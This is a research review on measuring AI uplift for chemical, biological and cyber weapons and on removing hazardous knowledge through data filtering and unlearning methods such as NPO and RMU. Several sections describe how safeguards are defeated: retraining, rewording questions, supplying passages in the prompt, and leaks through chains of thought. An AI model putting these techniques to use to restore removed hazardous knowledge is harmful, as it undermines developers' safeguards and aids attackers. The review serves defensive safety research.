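WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that cost more than $200,000 to develop. Li and colleagues didn't want to publish a collection of dangerous information, so the questions cover proxy knowledge, meaning topics that lead up to the hazardous material, are closely related to it or form one part of it. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question.

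A low score on WMDP is more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer questions about the surrounding science probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. But Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Random guessing would score 25%, and multiple-choice tests have other flaws that can inflate scores. WMDP also tests more than recall, because some of its cybersecurity questions require reasoning about program code.

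The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues released in 2025, measures how well a model can troubleshoot practical problems in virology experiments. For each question, the model has to pick out every correct statement from a list, which makes it much harder to guess the right answer. On a question with six statements, someone who flips a coin for each would get the whole question right about once in 64 tries.

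The best model in the original study outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, identifies the model as OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. Recent models are at least broadly comparable. The biosecurity organization SecureBio tested OpenAI's latest flagship before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable across the biology benchmarks, with mixed changes from earlier models but no distinct jump.

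A model that scores high on the virology test may have read about similar failures in methods papers or online discussions rather than inferred the answers. The model also gets a clear description of the problem, written by an expert. A beginner may not notice the detail that matters or know what to call it.

### Does repeating public information matter?

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other resources available, usually the internet. If danger is judged by uplift, a model that only repeats public information adds little danger. For example, if it recites a textbook page that a search engine would have found in seconds, the uplift is close to zero, even if the page looks alarming.

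The usual reply is that finding a page is only part of the work. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, are concerned about models that reduce the time, skill or judgement a non-expert needs to turn "dispersed information into a coherent plan of action". (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) A model can gather facts from sources the user would not have known to look for, select the relevant ones when sources disagree, and explain them to someone who would not understand the originals.

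Computer-based tests provide good evidence for this reply. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

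The novices without models had plenty of time to search, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. If the models had helped only by finding public pages, the novices without them should have been able to catch up. In one task, Zhang and colleagues gave the novices the published paper that documented the method they needed. The researchers expected this to shrink the measured uplift, because the novices would need help only with understanding the paper, not finding it.

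However, the written test scores come from only ten people, none of whom had a scientific background. They alternated between tasks with and without models. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them, so the novices must have ignored, misunderstood or failed to ask for some correct answers.

Some evidence also supports the sceptics, mainly from studies in which people plan an attack on paper. Gupta and colleagues describe a trial in which the research institute RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a model. Graders found no significant difference in the plans' viability (p = 0.64), though the models dated from the summer of 2023.

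Gupta and colleagues' own study, for Amazon, covered all four types of weapon. One group planned without a model on the first day and revised the plan with one on the second. Another group never had a model, and a third had one from the start. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. They sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but the study confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. Expert-quality instructions are weak evidence of uplift, because people with a search engine may be able to write plans about as good.

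The comparison between groups is more reliable than the comparison between days. Nobody revised a plan without using a model, so any improvement on the second day could partly reflect the extra time.

All these results also depend on what counts as "the internet alone". Search engines now show AI-written summaries, which Zhang and colleagues had to keep out of the comparison group but which an attacker would have no reason to avoid. As such tools spread, each new model could add less uplift even as the total uplift from AI grows.

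### What novices achieved in a laboratory

Planning an experiment is different from carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts, ran in a physical laboratory from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups: 77 used models and the internet, and 76 used the internet alone.

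The participants worked independently for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks imitated the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions for reaching them. The models were the leading ones from mid-2025, with the separate filters that screen for dangerous requests switched off.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five people without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The trial also provides little evidence about smaller effects, because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the observed rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

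After seeing these low numbers, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models would multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from cutting that chance by about a quarter to multiplying it by more than two and a half. They estimated an 85.5% probability of any benefit.

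Models seem to have helped most with getting started. Participants did best at growing cells, where 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and those with models finished about six days sooner. The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's public summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, seems right to conclude that models probably didn't have a large effect on completing the whole workflow, but that there were signs they helped modestly with individual tasks.

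The models in this trial came from the same generation as those in Zhang and colleagues' study, where novices became about four times as accurate. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that scores on biology questions overstate how much a model helps a beginner in the lab.

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Someone can read a correct description of healthy cells and still not recognize them under a microscope. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Beginners may also have been poor at using the models, since about 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. But using the models more was not associated with greater success at growing cells, so practice with chatbots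 alone might not have closed the gap.

### When the advice was wrong

Another possibility is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks. They focused on how participants chose which pieces of DNA to combine, a choice they could make entirely on a computer before they needed any manual skill.

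The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to their notebooks, only 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method.

| People counted as ready for the practical work | Number who succeeded | Success rate |
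|---|---|---|
| 56 (original count) | 12 | 21% |
| 29 (revised count) | 12 | 41% |

Novices in general may succeed less often than the higher rate suggests. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed there anyway. Still, nearly half of the 56 went wrong at a step that required no manual skill.

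This changes what we can conclude from the trial about future models. Better inference can correct a beginner's wrong choice of materials, even though better text can't supply manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find a larger uplift.

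In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further, arguing that an attacker's inexperience offers little protection because the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the participants without models taught themselves to grow cells. But about 93% of that group failed to complete the core workflow, even with a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks of paid time. An attacker would also have to obtain the materials and equipment, which the trial supplied.

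A larger uplift would raise the risk of an attack less than proportionally. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Most people who gain the skill would never want to use it for harm, and those who do would still face other obstacles.

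### Newer models and laboratory decisions

Laboratory trials can't keep pace with new models. METR reports that the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year. By the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, developers had released newer models. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. METR considers time and expertise greater obstacles than money.

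Researchers have instead tested newer models on records of real laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from drug discovery and genomics projects. They gave AI agents the records each laboratory had when it decided what to do next, and graded their choices against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory decided. The records came from private archives, so the agents were unlikely to have memorized them.

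GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. When Reilly and colleagues added a one-sentence hint, the agents showed that they had the relevant knowledge, so they had apparently failed to work out that it applied. But a hint can also give away part of the answer, so this result doesn't cleanly separate recall from inference.

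The scores are also uncertain. Each agent tried each task only once, and an agent could lose marks for proposing a different experiment that was as sensible as the one the laboratory chose.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a related test of 100 routine tasks based on raw data. Most earlier benchmarks used charts and images that scientists had selected for publication. Real laboratory work produces blurred images and conflicting measurements, and a model that has learned mainly from published results will have seen fewer of these.

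### Hazards that no document contained

When a model finds something new, the argument that the information is already public no longer applies, because a search engine cannot find it. Measuring uplift as a ratio is also uninformative if nobody succeeds without the model, since the baseline is then zero and even one success with the model makes the ratio infinite. Trials with novices are little help, because the people best placed to use a discovery are often experts.

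*How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* (Igiogbe, 2026) describes a harmless example from biology. Researchers at the Arc Institute used Evo 2, a model trained on about 9 trillion units of DNA, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They used a virus first isolated in 1935 as a template and built the most promising designs, some of which produced working viruses. These were the first viable genomes of this kind designed by an AI.

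No training document contained those genomes, so they count as inference. But Evo 2 produced them by continuing patterns it had learned from existing DNA, much as a language model continues a sentence, not by reasoning in words about what each gene should do. Igiogbe asks how producing a working design differs from understanding why it works. The difference may matter less for safety than for science, because a dangerous design would still be dangerous without that understanding.

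Evaluators can test for discovery by using answers that nobody has published. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two OpenAI tests of discovery. In Bio-Probe, a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. Its estimates are checked against 21 results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and have not shared publicly. In EUREKA-Bench, a model must invent new methods for prediction problems in biology, and each method's originality is graded separately from how well it works. Without the separate grade, a model could score well by recalling a good method from the literature.

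In software, new hazards are easier to find and check. Programmers constantly write new code, and a model can often test a suspected flaw by running the program. A model can't recall a flaw in new code, though it may recall the general type of mistake from earlier programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The mathematical results are clearer evidence of discovery because nobody had published solutions to those problems, whereas a benchmark may include flaws that people have already written about.

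Mathematical discovery can also be hazardous. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed, because they are in the underlying mathematics, but nobody had made them public. The companies say the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which rely on different mathematics.

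The companies told the US government about the weaknesses and are withholding their methods. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) credits the discovery to the models, while the joint statement credits researchers who were testing them. Without the methods, outsiders can't tell how much of the work the models did, or whether the decisive step was a new idea or an unexpected combination of published results. The models or the researchers had to derive the weaknesses, because there was no published account to recall.

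Two companies reached such findings separately, which suggests that others with similar models could do the same. The companies warn that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. Withholding the methods therefore only delays their spread, and both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027. They are also strengthening the safeguards that keep their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Filtering the training data could have prevented the discovery only if it had removed much of the underlying mathematics, which people also need to design secure systems.

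## Removing hazardous knowledge by filtering data and by unlearning

Data filtering leaves hazardous material out of a model's training data so that the model can't recall it. Developers can filter out a narrow subject, such as the parts of virology that would help someone spread a disease, but not one as broad as mathematics. Unlearning is used when a model has already been trained on the material.

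Both methods matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run without a provider's checks and retrain.

### Filtering out a subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering training data could keep a model ignorant of biology related to weapons. Their filter had two stages. The first checked each document for key terms, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. The rest went to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to tell hazardous biology from other text. The classifier could still approve a newspaper report on a hospital outbreak, for example, even if it contained two of the key terms. Because the classifier processed only the flagged documents, running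 it took less than 1% as much computation as training the main model.

The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The final phase, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, contained a larger share of scientific and instructional text. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter", they skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the keyword list flagged, or 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. For a weaker version, they used the classifier only in the final phase, where they dropped 4.96% of documents.

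The strong filter discarded about one document in twelve. Many of those must have been harmless, since O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than miss something. They found no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading, but they acknowledge that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests don't detect.

Many questions in the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, can be answered correctly without that knowledge. Always picking the longest answer would score 46%, while the unfiltered model scored about 50%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that presented each option separately and measured the probability the model assigned to it. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

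### Retraining and open-book tests

To simulate an attack, the researchers then retrained the filtered models on the removed subject. The models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of the best, circuit breaking, trains a model so that hazardous text no longer produces the internal activity it used to. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same retraining taught the filtered models nothing about the missing subject.

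The likely reason is that a safeguard added later only suppresses knowledge that is still in the weights, and almost any retraining can weaken the safeguard. An attacker who retrains a filtered model has to teach it the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens isn't very much, because anyone able to retrain a model for 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, given how much WMDP cost to produce. Nobody has yet established how good the text would have to be, so it's hard to say how much the difficulty of getting it would hold back a real attacker.

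The filtered models could still use hazardous information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, which included the abstract in the prompt. They lacked the facts but could still read a passage and use the information in it, much like the model from which Merullo and colleagues had edited out memorized text.

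An attacker can therefore use retrieval to supply knowledge the model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a filtered model with a search tool would probably offer little uplift, since the attacker could search directly. But the computer-based biology tests suggest that a model that can explain and combine what it finds may still help a novice considerably.

Circuit breaking did better on the open-book test. Models with this safeguard tended to answer incorrectly even when the prompt contained the answer, so circuit breaking complements filtering. But none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

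The open-book result is useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could filter the training data and then give trusted scientists access to a database of the removed material, without training a second model for them.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on deliberately false documents about the hazardous subject. They found no convincing advantage over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

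### Facts and tendencies

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. The earlier researchers proposed that a model needs some experience of harmful text to avoid producing it.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is true of tendencies, such as insulting people or going along with harmful requests, but not of precise knowledge. A model can learn to be rude from almost any part of the internet, and doesn't need any particular fact to do so. But the details of a laboratory technique appear in relatively few documents and are hard to guess.

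This hypothesis would explain why the studies disagree, but they also used different models and tests, and nobody has compared the two kinds of filtering in one controlled experiment. It also barely applies to general skills such as programming, which models don't learn from any small set of documents. The case for filtering is therefore much stronger when a dangerous capability depends on recall than when it depends on inference.

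Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* that to remove an ability completely, a developer has to find nearly all the data that gives rise to it. This is difficult because researchers can't yet reliably trace abilities back to particular data.

Knowledge and skill are harder to separate in models of biological sequences than in language models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on protein databases with the viral proteins removed. The models, which had between 35 million and 3 billion parameters, became worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins, and the effect was stronger in the larger models. Such a model's predictions depend on having seen similar proteins, even though it doesn't recall written facts about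 viruses. Filtering may therefore limit some kinds of biological design as well as recall.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page even if only one paragraph is hazardous. Yet models can learn from short fragments, as OpenAI's GPT-2 did when it picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve related knowledge of biology.

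First they needed text with the medical tokens marked. They ran documents through an existing language model and used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into interpretable features. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. This let them mark a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" instead of just the last word. They then used these labels to train a much smaller classifier that needed less compute, and ran it over the training data.

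Rathi and Radford tried two ways of using the labels. The first let the model read the medical tokens but did not train it to predict them. The second replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never saw them.

The researchers measured the effect by estimating how much computation it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicted medical text equally badly. For their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters and was trained with placeholders in place of filtered tokens, this was about 1/7,000 of the computation they had used. For document filtering, it was about 1/30. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, while token filtering caused only a slight loss in biology and none in more distant subjects. Filtered models often answered health questions with nonsense, including one answer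 that began, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

Filtering might also make a model harder to control, because the model could fail to recognize subjects it should refuse to discuss. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model with document filtering refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

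The researchers think the model with placeholders had an easy task because it only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. If so, a developer who removed two subjects might struggle to make the model treat them differently, since filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease.

Token filtering also depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy. When Rathi and Radford added a few more errors to its labels, filtering became much less effective. A developer can compensate by also removing doubtful tokens, but the model then learns less about other subjects. And a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. The largest model in these tests had 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, so we can't be confident that filtering will keep getting more effective as models grow.

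### What developers filter

Most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked the results. So outsiders can't tell whether any of these filters resembles the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

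The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Beam's developers removed duplicates, sensitive personal data and "not safe for work" content before training. This kind of filtering does more to prevent leaks of personal data than to limit hazardous knowledge. The developers leave filters designed for individual harms to future work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes data filtering as effective against some unwanted abilities and promising for open-weight models. It finds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It also warns of high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality.

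The filter in *Deep Ignorance* took little compute to run, but correcting a mistake would take a lot. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that if a hazardous ability survives, the developer has to adjust the data and train the model again. For a leading model, that could mean repeating months of work. Unlearning is attractive largely because it avoids this retraining.

### How unlearning works

A developer who wants a model to unlearn something collects two sets of text. The forget set covers what the model should lose, such as papers on dangerous viruses. The retain set covers what it should keep, such as general biology. Most methods then adjust the weights to make this total as small as possible:

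Total loss = L_forget(θ; D_f) + γ × L_retain(θ; D_r)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, D_f for the forget set and D_r for the retain set. L_forget is high while the model still performs well on the forget set, and L_retain rises if the model gets worse on the retain set. γ sets how much retention counts. The model loses useful abilities if γ is too low and hardly forgets anything if it is too high.

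The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that each step makes the forget set less probable. That probability can keep shrinking towards zero, so the method has no natural stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that a model trained this way soon collapsed and wrote gibberish about everything.

Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts a method for training chatbots on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. In unlearning there is no preferred answer, so Zhang and colleagues dropped that half of the formula and treated each text in the forget set as a rejected answer. This gives:

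L_forget = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

The ratio r is the probability that the model now gives a text, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. The setting β controls how soon the method eases off. Training proceeds as follows:

1. At the start, the model hasn't changed, so r is 1 for every text, and NPO pushes the probability down as hard as gradient ascent would.
2. As a text becomes less probable, r falls and the push weakens. Its strength relative to gradient ascent is 2r^β / (1 + r^β). With β set to 1, that is about 18% once the text is a tenth as probable as before, and 2% once it is a hundredth as probable.
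3. Texts that the model has already forgotten therefore have almost no further effect, and training concentrates on the others.

If β is close to zero, the push hardly weakens and NPO turns back into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on a model that had learned the biographies of 200 invented authors. Earlier methods had worked poorly for making the model forget a tenth of the biographies. NPO, combined with training on the retain set, gave reasonable results even when the model had to forget half of them.

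For hazardous knowledge, researchers more often use representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP. It changes the activations inside the model instead of directly lowering the probability of a text. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, write its two losses as:

L_forget = average of ‖M_θ(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set

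L_retain = average of ‖M_θ(x) − M_θ₀(x)‖² over the retain set

M_θ(x) is the list of activations that text x produces at one chosen layer, and θ₀ stands for the original weights. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a layer in the middle of the model, and pick a list of random numbers, u, and a scaling factor, c. These stay fixed and together set a meaningless target.
2. Feed in text from the forget set and measure how far its activations are from the target.
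3. Feed in text from the retain set and measure how far its activations have moved from those of the original model.
4. Adjust the weights to shrink both distances, and repeat.

Suppose the layer has only two activations, a hazardous passage produces (2, 1), and the target is (6, 8). The forgetting loss is then 4² + 7², or 65. An adjustment that reached the target exactly would remove this loss. But if it also moved the activations for a harmless passage from (3, 5) to (3, 4), it would add a retention loss of 1. With γ at 100, the total would rise from 65 to 100, so training would move toward a different adjustment that left the harmless passage's activations unchanged.

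After training, hazardous text produces something like noise at the chosen layer, which the later layers can't use. The model may then write gibberish about the subject, but it mostly keeps its other abilities. The procedure doesn't require changing the weights that stored the hazardous facts, so the model may still contain those facts but be unable to use them.

### Hidden or removed

Two studies from 2024 indicate that this is largely what happens. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that scored 64% on the biology part of WMDP before RMU and 30% afterwards, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A little more training on harmless text raised the score back above 60%. That text did not contain the answers, so the model must have kept them. The researchers also recovered much of the knowledge without changing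 the weights. Ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse, failed in similar ways, and Łucki and colleagues question whether unlearning offers any practical advantage over it.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that could distinguish recovering old knowledge from learning it again. They define removal strictly. If an unlearning method has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the final weights should look no different from those of a model that had originally learned 1949 instead. Formally, the weights and the answer should have zero mutual information, meaning that knowing one does not help predict the other.

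Nobody can directly check whether a large model's weights still contain information it was meant to unlearn, so Deeb and Roger tested for it indirectly. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of different historical events, then retrained it on most of them and tested it on the rest. Learning some of the facts shouldn't help a model guess the others, so any improvement has to come from information still in the weights.

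After retraining, the models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy for every method tested, including RMU and a version of gradient ascent. This counts only unlearning that left other abilities largely intact. Guessing contributes to accuracy, so 88% is not the share of facts that survived. On questions with four options, a model that scored 70% before unlearning and then lost all the facts would still score 25% by guessing, or 36% of its original accuracy. 88% is far above that, so most of the facts were clearly still there.

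Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning works better on facts learned in fine-tuning than on facts learned in pretraining. That weakens the evidence from tests such as the one with 200 invented authors, because the model learned their biographies in fine-tuning. Hazardous knowledge mostly comes from pretraining, where the same facts appear in many contexts.

More recent results are similar. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, examined six unlearning methods on three models. Unlearning often seemed to work by reducing a model's attention to the important words in a question, and rewording the question brought back much of the missing knowledge. When unlearning was aggressive enough to prevent this, it tended to damage the model's general abilities, because it also penalized common words that every task needs.

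In direct comparisons, filtering has resisted attempts to restore the removed knowledge better than unlearning has. In Rathi and Radford's tests, an attacker needed 13 times as much medical text to restore the medical knowledge of the largest model trained with placeholders as to restore that of a model that had gone through RMU. Document filtering required only about 1.5 times as much text as RMU.

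### Suppression during pretraining

Newer work combines filtering and unlearning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them for gradient ascent during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that made medical text less probable. Gradient ascent usually severely damages a finished model, but here ordinary training kept repairing the damage to the model's abilities outside medicine.

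The researchers then retrained each model on medical papers until it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table shows how many tokens that took.

| Method | Model with 113 million parameters | Model with 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
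| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

With suppression, the larger model took about 20 times as much effort to restore as with filtering alone. Suppression had little effect on general text. It reduced performance most in medicine, much less in biology, and less still in other subjects. Adding RMU to filtering made little difference in either model.

All these numbers are small in absolute terms. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the larger model's pretraining data, and an attacker could process that much text very cheaply. The filtered model here recovered after 100,000 tokens, while those in *Deep Ignorance* resisted about 300 million. The two studies covered different subjects, and one used much larger models, but the main reason for the gap may be what they measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical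 papers, and a model can improve at that by picking up their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specific facts, which a model can't pick up in the same way. If that explanation is right, the 100,000-token figure understates how much training a filtered model would need before it could answer a precise technical question.

Glarou and Jaggi also tested only harmless medical knowledge in small models. The advantage of suppression grew with model size across the sizes they tried, but they don't claim that it would carry over to hazardous subjects or to models hundreds of times larger.

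### Answers that leak through the reasoning

Reasoning models create another problem for unlearning because they write out a chain of thought before they answer. Wang and colleagues applied RMU to two such models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tested them on WMDP. Both models' final answers scored about 31%, which suggested that unlearning had worked. But a second language model, used as a judge, found that 19.7% of the smaller model's chains of thought and 31.2% of the larger one's still supported the correct answer, ruled out a wrong option or supplied a relevant fact.

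A user who can read the reasoning could therefore get the information even though the final answer was wrong. An evaluator who checked only the answers would miss this.

Wang and colleagues tried two simple remedies: making the model begin with an empty chain of thought, and penalizing words such as "wait" that often introduce a further step. Neither cut the leaks by more than about four percentage points. RMU also damaged the larger model's reasoning, lowering its average score on three hard mathematics and science tests from 65.7% to 48.9%. NPO reduced the scores to zero.

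Wang and colleagues developed R²MU, which extends RMU to the chain of thought. They prompt the model to reason about parts of the forget set, then train its activations for that reasoning towards the same kind of random target that RMU uses. To protect other reasoning, they also train the model to keep its original activations on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Leaks fell to 1.0% in the smaller model and to zero in the larger one. The larger model's average on the three reasoning tests recovered to 63.0%. The researchers did not test whether retraining would restore the knowledge.

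The low leak rates may be partly misleading. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) applied R²MU to a model that had learned about invented authors. On at least 95% of questions about the authors it was supposed to forget, the model's reasoning broke down, for example into endless repetition with no final answer. Wang and colleagues' scoring counts irrelevant text as successful forgetting, so it would give a collapsed chain of thought a perfect score. The model could still do mathematics, but a model that breaks down whenever someone mentions a subject is of little use to people with legitimate questions near that subject. Its breakdowns also reveal which subjects the developer tried to remove.

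Maccoby and Wang intervene while the model is writing, without changing its weights. A small classifier checks each sentence of the reasoning for information the model is meant to forget. At the first leak, the system cuts off the rest of the reasoning and inserts a signal that steers the model towards saying it doesn't know. The model then continues, and the system repeats the check. In their tests, no final answer revealed the information, almost none of the reasoning did, and the reasoning never collapsed.

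*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, draws the same distinction between methods that change a model's weights and methods that act only at run time. Changing the weights can damage the model's general ability. Run-time methods preserve that ability but may leave the underlying knowledge in place. This may be acceptable for a company that keeps its weights private, but it doesn't protect an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the run-time methods.

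## When a model works out again what was removed

Even if unlearning erased a fact so completely that no retraining could bring it back, the model might still re-derive it by reasoning from other things it knows. If A and B together imply C, deleting C achieves little as long as the model keeps A, B and the ability to combine them.

### How many facts have to go

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an invented family. A developer wants a model to forget that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. The model also knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Camila's husband, so it can work out that Wyatt is her child.

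In a slightly larger version of this family, the deletions quickly add up. Suppose the model knows six facts:

1. Camila's child is Wyatt.
2. Wyatt's mother is Camila.
3. Camila's husband is Xavier.
4. Wyatt's father is Xavier.
5. Wyatt's sister is Ruby.
6. Ruby's mother is Camila.

The developer must delete fact 1, which is the target, and fact 2, which states the same relationship from Wyatt's side. Facts 3 and 4 together imply the target, as do facts 5 and 6, so the developer must also delete one fact from each pair. That makes four deletions at minimum, and there are four possible sets. For example, deleting facts 1, 2, 3 and 6 leaves the facts about who Wyatt's father and sister are, which don't imply his relationship to Camila. But hiding that one relationship also removes a marriage and the identity of another child's mother.

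Wu and colleagues call this deep unlearning. Let K be the facts a model knows, R the rules for combining them, and U the facts that an unlearning method removes. Ω(K∖U, R) stands for the remaining facts plus everything that follows from them. The method has deeply unlearned a fact k if:

k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R)

A set of deletions is minimal if restoring any one of them would make k deducible again.

Real rules are seldom this strict. Xavier might have had Wyatt with someone else before he married Camila, so facts 3 and 4 support only a good guess, though that may be all an attacker needs. *GONE* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning linked facts, includes chains from a film to its director and then to a country. It also includes looser associations, such as what an object is used for, which often have several valid answers. Technical knowledge is full of such associations, and nobody can list all the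 rules that connect them.

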